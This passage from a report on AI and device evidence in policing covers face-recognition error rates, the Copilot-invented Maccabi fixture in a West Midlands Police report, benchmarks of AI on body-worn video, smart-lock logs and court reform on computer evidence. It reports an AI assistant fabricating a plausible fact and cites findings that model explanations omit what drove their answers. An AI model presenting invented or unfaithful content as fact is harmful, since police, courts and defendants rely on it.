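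The Croydon pilot had an even lower rate, with one false alert in more than 470,000 face scans, which may include the same commuter many times. That rate doesn't count people on the watchlist whom the system missed, and with so few errors, it could be low partly by chance. A system that averaged three false alerts over that many scans would still produce one or none about a fifth of the time.

The figure also leaves out people the cameras missed. If the system recognises 89% of wanted people, about 21 walk past without an alert for every 173 it finds, and it misses more at a stricter threshold. The Met can't count these people because it doesn't know they were there. It could estimate the number by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past, as the laboratory did.

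The Met did not publish the total number of alerts in Croydon either. With 173 arrests, there were at least 174 alerts, so at most about 0.6% of them were wrong. This is a strong result, and more useful than the rate per face.

A trial on London's railways shows why the false-match rate per face is a poor measure of success. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. That is a slightly lower false-match rate per face than Croydon's. According to Bot Mutiny, police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in five months, made 122 arrests and recorded nine false alerts. That is one false alert per 153,000 faces, or up to 7% of alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police there calculated their error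 rate.

### Accurate systems, unequal use

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal risks. A system might wrongly flag one passer-by in 57,000, whatever their sex or ethnicity. If police used it in one town centre 20 times a year and in another twice, people in the first would face ten times as many false alerts. They would also have their faces scanned ten times as often, however accurate the software was.

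London Assembly member Zoë Garbett has pointed out that more than half of the Met's 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a larger share of Black residents than the city as a whole. The Met replies that it sends the cameras to crime hotspots. This is a fair reason, since people who live near a hotspot are also more likely to be victims, but it is less persuasive where the hotspot map partly reflects where officers have patrolled before.

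Whom police search for also affects who is wrongly matched in the national database. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.7, 37% of top false matches would be Black women and 4% would be white men if police searched equally often for each group. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 9% would be Black women and 29% would be white men. The laboratory concluded that the choice of pictures can affect fairness more than bias in the software does.

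The software's bias still matters. In the arrest-based estimate, Asian men are 27% of the people wrongly listed but about 7% of those arrested. Black women are 9% of those wrongly listed and 1% of those arrested, while White men are 29% of those wrongly listed and 69% of those arrested.

The clearest evidence of unequal use comes from face scans that officers take with their phones. South Wales officers choose whom to photograph, and in 2025 they scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which draws on figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They were also 11% of people arrested in the area, so even relative to arrests they were about two and a half times as likely as white people to be scanned.

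Officers scanned more than half of the people because they suspected them of a crime, or believed they were unlawfully at large or breaching bail. The numbers are small, and a few operations could account for part of the gap. But the force itself accepts that the disparity is worrying, and says it is looking again at how officers use the scans.

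## How reliable is AI that writes, summarises and watches video for the police?

A summary of a witness statement can't be checked against a single right answer, as a face search can, and a false sentence in it can read just as well as a true one. In 2025 a false claim from a general-purpose AI assistant ended up in a police report about a football match in Birmingham.

### The match that never took place

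Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police briefed the city council's safety advisory group, which advises on conditions for such events. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting club no tickets. After strong public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report. The report said Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

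No such match took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. Craig Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, explained in a letter to MPs how the error arose. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the officer planning the operation. That officer put it in his plan, and the intelligence manager repeated it to senior officers on 17 September. Nobody seems to have looked up the fixture, a check of about a minute, in the seven weeks before it went into the report.

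The invented match probably did not decide the ban. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the case for the Home Secretary and found that the police briefing on 16 October had not included the match (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). But the commanders had known of it when they recommended the ban, and the safety advisory group was relying on the written report to reconsider the ban.

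It was only one of eight errors that Cooke listed. The police had written that 5,000 officers were deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch police described one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's case. It is unclear how many of these errors came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

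The force at first denied using AI. On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and not from an AI search. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search, although others in the force already knew about the AI search by then. A football officer had also searched Google, which may explain some of the confusion. Guildford said he learned about the use of Copilot on 9 January, and he then wrote to the committee to apologise. In its report, published on 22 February, the committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

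On 14 January, the day Cooke's letter came out, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). Guildford had retired by 16 January. The radio station LBC reported that the force blocked all access to Copilot.

The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), opened an investigation on 19 January. In August the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep the errors out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

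### Why open-ended text is hard to test

The intelligence manager's question had one right answer, which a list of fixtures would have supplied. Copilot runs on a language model, which produces likely text, and that text can include a fixture that looks real but isn't. Relins and Birks argue that police rules for AI don't allow for the difference between likely text and correct text. The rules cover whether a tool is accurate, unbiased, explainable and accountable. Relins and Birks think testers can assess these qualities in narrow AI because its developers define the task in advance, but that each becomes much harder to assess when the output is open-ended text.

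The accuracy of a summary is hard to check because every sentence can be true while the whole misleads, for example by omitting that the witness first described somebody else. Even for computer code, which is easier to check, Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test by Rein in which code that passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

Bias is harder to detect in written text than in numerical scores. The National Physical Laboratory could compare false match rates for Black women and white men because it could count the errors for each group. A language model might describe one man as "aggressive" and another who behaved the same way as "distressed". Nobody would notice this bias from a single report, and few forces have the staff to compare thousands. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models which passed direct tests for bias still associated race with crime and weapons in indirect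 tests.

An analyst can explain a narrow tool's output by changing one input, such as a suspect's age, and seeing how the risk score changes. A language model will write an explanation if asked, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that such explanations often left out what had determined the answer. If the intelligence manager had asked Copilot to justify the West Ham fixture, it might have produced a fluent account of a match that never took place.

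Accountability suffers because generated text doesn't look like a machine's output. An officer who sees a similarity score of 0.71 knows she has to decide what to do with it, but a well-written assessment reads like a colleague's work, and it is less clear which judgements are the software's and which are hers. Relins and Birks add that the qualities that make such text persuasive don't show that it is right. They cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments were about politics, so they are only indirect evidence about police summaries.

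Relins and Birks also think the low cost of general-purpose AI is a safety problem. To build a narrow tool, developers must define the task, collect examples and measure errors, which is much of the work of checking that it is safe. With general-purpose AI, people can skip that work because a new use needs only a prompt.

Expert evaluation and human review, the two usual remedies, may not make these tools reliable. Experts cannot properly evaluate a summarising tool without an agreed method, and there isn't one yet. A human reviewer can only recognise a wrong analysis by working out the right one, so the tool saves little work unless she skips that step, in which case she hasn't really checked it.

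Relins and Birks therefore want forces to use narrow tools where they can and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence for specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was good enough and could withdraw approval if a supplier changed the model.

### Where the argument is too broad

This argument is strong for summaries and assessments but weaker for simpler tasks. Whether testers can score an output depends more on the task than on the model. If a general-purpose model transcribes an interview, a person can type up the same recording and count the differences. The same method works for redacting names or extracting number plates from a statement. But the pause that Relins and Birks propose would cover these tools too.

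PoliceAI's planned benchmarks, which are tests on fixed material with agreed answers, could start with transcription and redaction, the easiest tasks to score. Good results could meet Relins and Birks's condition for ending the pause on those tasks, since they ask only for evidence about each use. As they point out, models change, so last year's score may not apply to this year's version. But rerunning a transcription benchmark takes much less work than having experts reread 500 summaries.

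Bias in text can be tested. Bai and colleagues designed tests that detected hidden associations in language models. A police force could give a model several hundred incident reports twice, changing only the names, and compare how the summaries describe each person. This would miss some bias, but it would reveal consistent differences in wording.

The objection to human review holds for some errors but not others, because checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. If software searches 800 hours of footage for a man with a red rucksack, an officer can check each result in seconds. The West Ham match was just as easy to check. Omissions are harder to check, because nobody can tell what a summary of a 400-page file has left out without knowing what is in the file.

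Being able to measure errors also does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. Testers could measure the bias in the national face search, but forces still returned to a setting that produced more of it. A pause might not have helped in West Midlands either, where the committee saw evidence that the Copilot search was unauthorised. Staff can reach a general-purpose assistant through a web browser, so a pause would need technical blocks as well as a rule.

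### Identifying knives

A November 2026 study by Mustafa and Husain at the University of Surrey tested AI on identifying a knife, which has a right answer, and on describing what happens in body-worn video, where the answers are much less certain.

The knife tool, KnifeHunter, compares an officer's photograph with 25,250 images of 543 kinds of knife and ranks the closest matches. The images came from a police evidence store, a retailer and UK Border Force seizures. The researchers tested it with 443 photographs of medium difficulty and 150 hard ones. Many of the hard photographs came from investigations, and some showed knives that were upside down, badly lit or largely hidden. They also added about 125,000 irrelevant images to the database to make the search more realistic.

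The best version scored 85.7% on the medium photographs and 63.4% on the hard ones. These scores are mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the list the right images appear. Suppose the database has three images of the right knife, and the tool ranks them first, second and fifth. The shares of correct results down to each of those places are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 87%. If the three images came first, fourth and eighth, the shares would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/8, and the average would be 63%. The top result is correct in both examples, so a score of 63.4% does not mean that the top match is wrong 37% of the time.

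Poor photographs lowered the score far more than a bigger database did. Adding irrelevant images lowered it by less than two points on the hard set, while moving from the medium set to the hard set lowered it by about 22. The lower score is probably the better guide to real investigations.

Police forces across the UK have used KnifeHunter, including in a national knife crime campaign, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. The test also did not examine what happens when a knife is missing from the database, in which case every knife on the ranked list would be wrong. A wrong match also gives police wrong details about the knife, such as whether the law might treat it as an offensive weapon. The researchers want an analyst to confirm every match and treat it as a lead.

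### Describing body-worn video

For the video test, Mustafa and Husain collected 27 published recordings from 16 British forces, totalling 118 minutes. Annotators marked when each of 16 types of event happened, such as handcuffing, Taser use or a foot chase. The researchers then compared four systems, three of which used general-purpose models released in 2026 that take in both pictures and sound. The fourth, which the researchers put together themselves, used one program to describe the pictures, another to transcribe the speech, and OpenAI's GPT-5 to merge the two. GPT-5 also tidied up the other three systems' output, so their scores don't reflect the models alone.

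| System | Word error rate | Speaker correct | Event F1 | Events unsupported by footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey combination | 5.7% | 72.3% | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7.9% | 69.2% | 60.6 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 63.8% | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (Nvidia) | 13.7% | 52.4% | 49.7 | 29.5% |

Event F1 combines the share of reported events that match a real one with the share of real events that the system reported. If a recording has 100 real events and a system reports 100, of which 63 match, both shares are 63% and so is the F1. The other 37 reports match no real event, and the system has missed 37 real events.

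A reported event counts as a match if it is the right type and the time it shares with the real event, divided by the total time the two cover, is at least 0.3. For example, if an officer restrains someone from second 10 to second 20, a report of seconds 14 to 26 counts because the two share six of 16 seconds, or 0.38. A report of seconds 17 to 27 does not count because they share only three of 17 seconds, or 0.18.

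An event can therefore fail to match and still be real. The unsupported rate is a more serious measure, the share of reported events that the recording does not back up. At 13.6%, about two events in a list of 15 would be unsupported. Not all unsupported events are invented, because the category also includes duplicates, partly correct events and events that the footage was too unclear to settle. Another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, judged whether events were supported and agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 that people had judged unsupported. Because 25 is a small sample, its true rate of wrongly accepting such events could be as high as one in five.

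The Surrey system's F1 score varied widely between recordings. It was 68.3 on those under two minutes, 53.0 on those over five, and 49.7 on three dominated by shouting or crowd noise. Real police footage may be harder still, because clips in London's camera trial averaged about 15 minutes, while the median length in this test was under two and a half. The systems also processed only one frame a second, so they could miss a quick movement.

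The test has other weaknesses. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, so violent and controversial incidents are over-represented and routine stops are scarce. The models may have seen the footage or news reports about it during training, which would inflate their scores. The annotators corrected lists of events drafted by two other AI models, so they may have missed events that the lists left out. The researchers designed the top-scoring system themselves and ran each system only once, so the top system's 2.5-point lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it is better. Stronger models have come out since, and a rerun might give lower error rates.

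Even so, the results are useful because they come from British police footage and include errors that would matter in a case file. Mustafa and Husain conclude that no system they tested could replace a human reviewer.

### Transcripts, translations and summaries

Word error rate is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A 20-minute interview has perhaps 3,000 words, so a rate of 5.7% would mean about 170 errors. Most would be harmless, such as "a" for "the". But if the only error turned "I did not hit him" into "I did hit him", the rate would be 0.03% and the transcript would contain a false confession. A benchmark for police work should therefore also count errors in names, numbers, places and negatives separately.

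The Surrey rates may make the systems look slightly better than they are. Annotators made the reference transcripts by correcting the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which may favour systems that make the same choices as Whisper. The researchers also left out speech that the annotators could not understand.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio segments they tested. Nearly 40% of these additions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence. The tests date from 2023, and newer systems may do this less. A detective might act on an invented sentence, even though such additions would barely change the average error rate.

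Every system was worse at identifying who was speaking than at recognising the words. The best one failed to label 27.7% of utterances correctly, including speech it missed completely. Overlapping speech, which is common in arguments and arrests, also counts against a system because the researchers score each person's words separately and one line of transcript can match only one person's words.

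These problems could be worse for people with some accents. In a 2020 American test, Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognisers from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but the result shows how large the gap can be. The Surrey researchers chose not to record anyone's ethnicity, age or sex, which protects the privacy of the people filmed but means the study can't show whether the systems understood some groups less well.

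The study did not test translation, which can introduce further errors. An officer can replay an English interview to check a transcript, but she cannot check a translation from Kurdish unless she speaks Kurdish. Asking the software to translate its English back into Kurdish is a weak check, because it may repeat or undo its own mistake. If transcription, translation and summarising each preserve 95% of the important facts and make independent mistakes, only about 86% of those facts will reach the reader.

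Summaries can fail by omitting facts, and a test that checks only for false statements will not detect this. A system could cut its unsupported rate to almost nothing by reporting only the few events it detected with the highest confidence. Mustafa and Husain therefore read that rate alongside F1, which falls when a system misses real events. PoliceAI could test written summaries in a similar way, by having experienced prosecutors list the facts that a reader of each file must know, such as a failed identification or a witness's poor eyesight, and then counting how many appear in the summary. The prosecutors would not always agree, but even a rough score would be more informative than asking officers whether they like the tool.

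### Following one claim back to the footage

Mustafa and Husain set three conditions for using AI on body-worn video. Reviewers must be able to trace each claim to the footage, the AI's failures must be visible, and people must be able to contest what it reports.

In an invented example, a summary of an arrest includes the sentence "The man threatened to hit the officer." The sentence is based on a record of an event from 4:12 to 4:18 in the recording, which lists a member of the public as the person acting and an officer as the target. The record links to a line of transcript, "I'll knock you out", which the system has also labelled as spoken by a member of the public. The reviewer clicks on the time, watches the six seconds of video and hears the threat, but the speaker is the man's friend, who is standing behind the officer.

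She found the error in seconds, which is how traceability should work. The study's speaker scores would not have caught it, because they measure whether a system can tell the police from everybody else, but not whether it can tell a suspect from his friend.

The timings are also imprecise. When the best system found a real event, the overlap between its timing and the true timing averaged 0.44. For two ten-second intervals, that means they are about four seconds apart, so a reviewer should start early and watch a little past the end. Similarly, requiring a source for every factual claim in written reports would probably have exposed the West Ham match as false, since no genuine fixture list would have included it.

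If a system's failures are visible, the reviewer knows when to be more suspicious. If the arrest took place outside a noisy pub, an overall F1 of 63.1 would give her too much confidence, so she should see the figure of 49.7 for noisy recordings instead. The study breaks down only the event scores by noise level, so it doesn't show how often the system confuses speakers in a crowd.

It is harder for the man to contest the claim than for the reviewer to check it. He first has to know that software wrote the sentence. His solicitor then needs the footage, the times, the model version, a log of its output and its error rates on similar recordings. The police hold all of this, and the defence sees it only through disclosure.

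The researchers present the three conditions as design goals and did not test whether people can trace, notice or contest errors. A timestamp might even make a false claim look as if someone had checked it. The researchers would require a person to compare every output that enters a record with the footage, and accept that this may shift the work of reviewing rather than reduce it.

A timestamp also can't point to something the summary leaves out. If the officer had pushed the man at 3:50 and the summary didn't mention it, the reviewer would have nothing to click on. She would find the push only by watching the earlier footage, and only if the officer's chest camera had recorded it.

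## Can output from AI and smart devices be used as evidence in court?

No rule in England and Wales bars evidence from AI or connected devices. According to Westminster Brief's *Automated Enforcement Technology* (2026), the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told MPs in March that the prosecution and defence decide what to put forward, and that judges and magistrates must make sure a jury sees only admissible evidence. Police mostly avoid the question of admissibility by using AI output as an investigative lead and proving the case with other evidence.

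### How a lead shapes a case

In the doorbell burglary described earlier, jurors do not need to hear that software scored the suspect's custody photograph at 0.71. The prosecution can play the doorbell clip and ask them to compare it with the defendant, or call an officer who knows him or an expert in comparing faces. The Court of Appeal approved all these methods in 2002. Finding the householder's laptop in the suspect's kitchen would be stronger evidence than any of them.

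Police forces have good reasons to use an AI match as a lead rather than as evidence in court. An officer needs only reasonable suspicion to make an arrest, whereas a jury must be sure to convict. If the prosecution doesn't rely on the match, it also doesn't have to call a witness to defend the software. Police have long treated anonymous tips the same way.

Problems arise when the later evidence isn't independent of the lead. Suppose a neighbour glimpsed the burglar, and police show her video clips of the suspect and eight people who look broadly like him, the minimum number in England and Wales. Suppose also that she picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks somebody half the time when he isn't. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the burglar than the others do, she would pick him about 6% of the time. She is therefore about 11 times as likely to pick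 the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

But software chose this suspect from millions of photographs because his face resembles the burglar's. If the witness would pick such a lookalike 30% of the time, she is only twice as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the chance of guilt was even beforehand, an ordinary identification raises it to 92%, while this one raises it to 67%. Jurors who hear only that a witness picked him out could not tell the difference. Evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as the stolen laptop, avoids the problem.

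The prosecution must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine its case. The candidate list from the face search surely qualifies, because the stranger who scored 0.68 might be the real burglar. But the defence can only ask for the list if it knows about the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that American police often hid their use of facial recognition, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Many defendants also plead guilty, so no court examines how police found them.

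### Devices in real cases

Device data reaches court more often than AI output does. Urquhart, Miranda and Podoletz (2022), in *Policing the smart home*, call household devices "invisible witnesses" because people stop noticing them while they keep recording. The name fits how the devices collect data, but lawyers can't cross-examine a device as they would a human witness.

In 2015 Richard Dabate told police in Connecticut that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie. Her Fitbit, a fitness tracker, recorded her moving for about an hour after he said she was shot. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the state's supreme court upheld the verdict in 2025, rejecting his argument that the Fitbit data was too unreliable to admit.

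In the English case, Mitesh Patel killed his wife, Jessica, in Middlesbrough in 2018 and blamed a burglar. The health app on his iPhone showed him running around the house while he staged the break-in. Urquhart and colleagues write that her app also showed him moving her body. Press reports of the trial say instead that her phone counted 14 steps as he carried it outside to make it look as if the burglar had dropped it. The phone recorded only its own movement, which a reader can easily mistake for a record of what a person did.

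The third case, from Arkansas, also began in 2015, when Victor Collins died in a hot tub at another man's house. A smart water meter recorded 140 gallons in about two hours, in a house that normally used no more than 10 gallons an hour. Police inferred that someone had washed away evidence. Urquhart and colleagues list this among the cases that devices helped solve, but prosecutors dropped the murder charge in 2017 because the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation.

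These cases suggest that device data is most useful for disproving a detailed false story. The Fitbit data only had to show that Connie Dabate was alive at a certain time, whereas the water meter data had to show why somebody used the water, which no meter can do. Urquhart and colleagues took their examples from press reports, which probably favour cases where the data helped to convict someone, so these examples can't show how often such data misleads.

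### One door log, tested

Suppose somebody stabs a man at 00:10 one night in July. Daniel, who lives ten minutes away in a flat with three others, says he came home at about 23:30 and went to bed. The flat has a smart lock with a door sensor, and the police say its log shows Daniel's code opening the door at 00:31.

To authenticate a smart lock's log, the prosecution has to show that it came from that lock. A screenshot of a flatmate's app is weak support. A file from the manufacturer, with the lock's serial number and a signed statement from an employee, is much stronger.

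**Continuity of custody.** The court needs to know who has held the record since it was made and whether anybody could have changed it. The data may still change after police seize the lock, because the lock may keep exchanging data with the company's servers and a flatmate with the app may be able to delete entries. Officers should get a copy quickly and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the copy since then, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

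Many companies store times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is an hour behind British clocks in July. Suppose the manufacturer's file lists the entry at 23:31 and an officer adds an hour to get 00:31. If the company had already converted the times, Daniel came home at 23:31, as he said. Clock drift matters less here. A cheap clock that gains or loses 50 parts in a million is out by about four seconds a day, or two minutes after an uncorrected month, which could still matter if the case depended on whether he had time to walk home. Police can check for both errors by opening the door at a time they have noted and asking the company for another copy of the file.

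A smart device's data file may contain the manufacturer's own codes, such as "event 4", rather than the words "door opened". The manufacturer can change what a code means in a software update, so the prosecution needs the documentation for the version the device was running at the time.

The log has no entry at 23:30, which seems to contradict Daniel. If the sensor misses one opening in 20, the missing entry is weak evidence against him. The chance of missing two openings would be one in 400 if the failures were independent, but a Wi-Fi fault could lose every entry for an hour.

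Testers could estimate a smart lock's error rate by opening the door 500 times with different codes and counting the mistakes. If they found none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. But English courts don't insist on a figure. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), a case about DNA mixtures, the Court of Appeal allowed experts to give opinions without a statistic if the scientific basis was reliable enough. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that the same standard of "sufficient reliability" should decide whether police can use a technology at all.

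Even a perfect smart lock log shows only that somebody used Daniel's code. If two flatmates know the code, police need other evidence of who used it, such as the location of Daniel's phone or footage from the street. Under English law, the recorded time is direct evidence because the lock logged it automatically. But a flatmate typed in the name "Daniel" when setting up the code, so under the Criminal Justice Act 2003 the prosecution has to prove that the flatmate entered the name correctly.

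Disclosure to the defence should include several weeks of the door log, not just one line. If Daniel's code often opens the door after midnight when he is at work, somebody else is using it.

Evidence from a device needs a witness who can explain it. The officer who requested a smart lock's file can say how she got it, but not how the lock determines which code to record. The engineer who knows may work abroad. Independent examiners don't fully solve this problem. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror (2021) gave 53 digital forensics examiners the same evidence and found that background information about the case influenced what they noticed, and that examiners given the same information often disagreed.

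A judge probably wouldn't exclude the log for any one of these faults. Judges can refuse evidence that would make a trial unfair, but they usually let the jury weigh faults like these. So Daniel's protection depends largely on whether his lawyer notices the problem with the hour.

### The presumption that computers work

Daniel's lawyer also starts at a disadvantage, because the courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence can show that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was reliable.

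Before 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer's document had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office had supported the change in the 1995 consultation, calling the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

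The Post Office then relied on its Horizon accounting system to prosecute the people who ran its branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight a year to more than 50 meant that either subpostmasters had become far more dishonest when the software arrived or the software was wrong. An Act of Parliament in May 2024 quashed most of the convictions that still stood.

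The subpostmasters could in theory have rebutted the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, repeatedly asked for such records before her trial in 2010 and did not get what she needed. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption was meant for instruments that people already knew to be trustworthy, not for all software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a bug in the courts service's own software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, and to a cover-up of the bug.

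Keeping section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective satisfy it for a shop's till rolls because she was familiar with how the tills worked. A Fujitsu manager could probably have done the same for Horizon. Section 69's test of whether a computer was operating properly is even less suitable for AI. Face matching software can be operating properly when it returns the wrong person, because some false matches are normal. A court needs to know how often the software is wrong with pictures like the one in the case.

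### Where reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs, video, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones.

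This distinction works for simple cases but is hard to apply to police tools. A doorbell clip is recorded and a face match score is generated, but a number-plate reader produces both a recorded photograph and generated text, which can be wrong. A doorbell app may label a clip "person detected", and software may sharpen the clip before the jury sees it. The phone extraction reports that the ministry would exclude are also produced by software that selects and interprets data.

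The call for evidence closed in April 2025. Ten months later, peers led by Baroness Chakrabarti tried to restore a version of section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords, accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. But she said the proposed rule was so broad that it would cover text messages, medical records and driver licensing printouts, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Officials were still evaluating the responses to the call for evidence.

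The peers returned in March with a narrower version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the minister's objection, since most defendants wouldn't dispute a text message they had sent. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements and their courts still function.

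Levitt, the minister, preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The Bill became law without it on 8 May 2026. Arbuthnot was willing to give Levitt the benefit of the doubt, but said her approach left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often isn't.

The rules may not be able to do much. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes them, had an item on its 1 May agenda about records that, like Daniel's door log, mix direct evidence with hearsay (statements people made outside court). But the item concerned compliance with conditions that already exist in law. In its June *Minutes* (2026), the committee accepts that its rules cannot decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges make. The presumption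 is also common law, so the same limit probably applies.

The committee could still require prosecutors to say early what software they rely on and what they know about its faults, which would have helped Misra. The rules it signed in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, do not change the parts on expert evidence or hearsay. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic proposal, goes further. It suggests three levels of scrutiny for different kinds of software, with the burden of proving reliability on the prosecution.

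### The forensic science code

The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official with statutory powers, sets standards for some of this work in England and Wales. The regulator's code of practice has had legal force since October 2023. It defines forensic activities and sets out which must comply, including recovering and analysing data from phones, computers and other storage devices. Organisations doing this work need validated methods and competent staff, and many activities also require accreditation from an independent body. Experts must declare in their reports whether they complied with the code.

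A breach of the code doesn't make evidence inadmissible, but the court can take it into account, so the code is useful to a defence lawyer who knows to ask about it. It is less help with Daniel's log because it governs the forensic unit that extracts or interprets the data, not the manufacturer of the lock that recorded it. A police examiner could follow the code perfectly and correctly report the time in the log, even if the lock had recorded the wrong time.

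### How American courts differ

American federal judges check expert evidence more formally before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, judges can consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate and whether other experts accept it. Some states consider only whether experts generally accept the method.

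A Washington state judge applied that older test to AI-enhanced video in 2024. Joshua Puloka, accused of shooting three people dead outside a bar, wanted to show jurors a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software, which produced about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not accept the technique and because the added detail came from the model's estimate of what should be there. The jury could still see the original. The prosecution opposed the enhanced video, but the same reasoning would apply if police sharpened a blurred doorbell clip.

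In 2023, New Jersey's appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of a facial recognition search, such as the system's error rates, the database and the other candidates. Police had arrested Francisco Arteaga for robbing a shop after a New York police search returned his photograph and witnesses then picked him from a set of pictures. Prosecutors argued that the software didn't matter because they would rely on the witnesses, but the court recognised that the search had shaped the identification.

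Since October 2024, Maryland law has barred prosecutors from introducing facial recognition results at trial, though police can still use them as leads. A result can help justify an arrest or a search warrant only if independent evidence supports it.

### The proposed federal rule on machine evidence

A gap remains when nobody testifies as an expert. An officer who ran a program without knowing how it works could present its conclusion to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to deal with this. Machine output would have to meet Rule 702 whenever a human witness would have to meet it to give the same conclusion. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

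Under that rule, a prosecutor could not have the officer who ran a face search tell jurors that the software matched the defendant, unless the court was satisfied that the software was reliable for the kind of picture used. The same would probably apply to a program that places a gunshot at a particular address. The rule would not affect a plain doorbell clip, because describing what it shows takes no expertise.

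Critics disagree about whether Rule 707 is needed. Thomas Allman, a lawyer, told a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that it was premature, since parties might never routinely offer generative AI evidence without an expert. He preferred a separate rule that would presume unreliable black-box evidence inadmissible. Others fear that Rule 707 would encourage people to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She would reword the rule to cover "computer-generated conclusions", which describes the problem more clearly than "machine-generated evidence".

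The committee reviewed the proposal on 7 May 2026. The Supreme Court must approve a federal rule and send it to Congress by 1 May for it to take effect that December, so Rule 707 could not apply before December 2027. It also would not bind state courts, which hear most American criminal cases.

### Reports that AI has drafted

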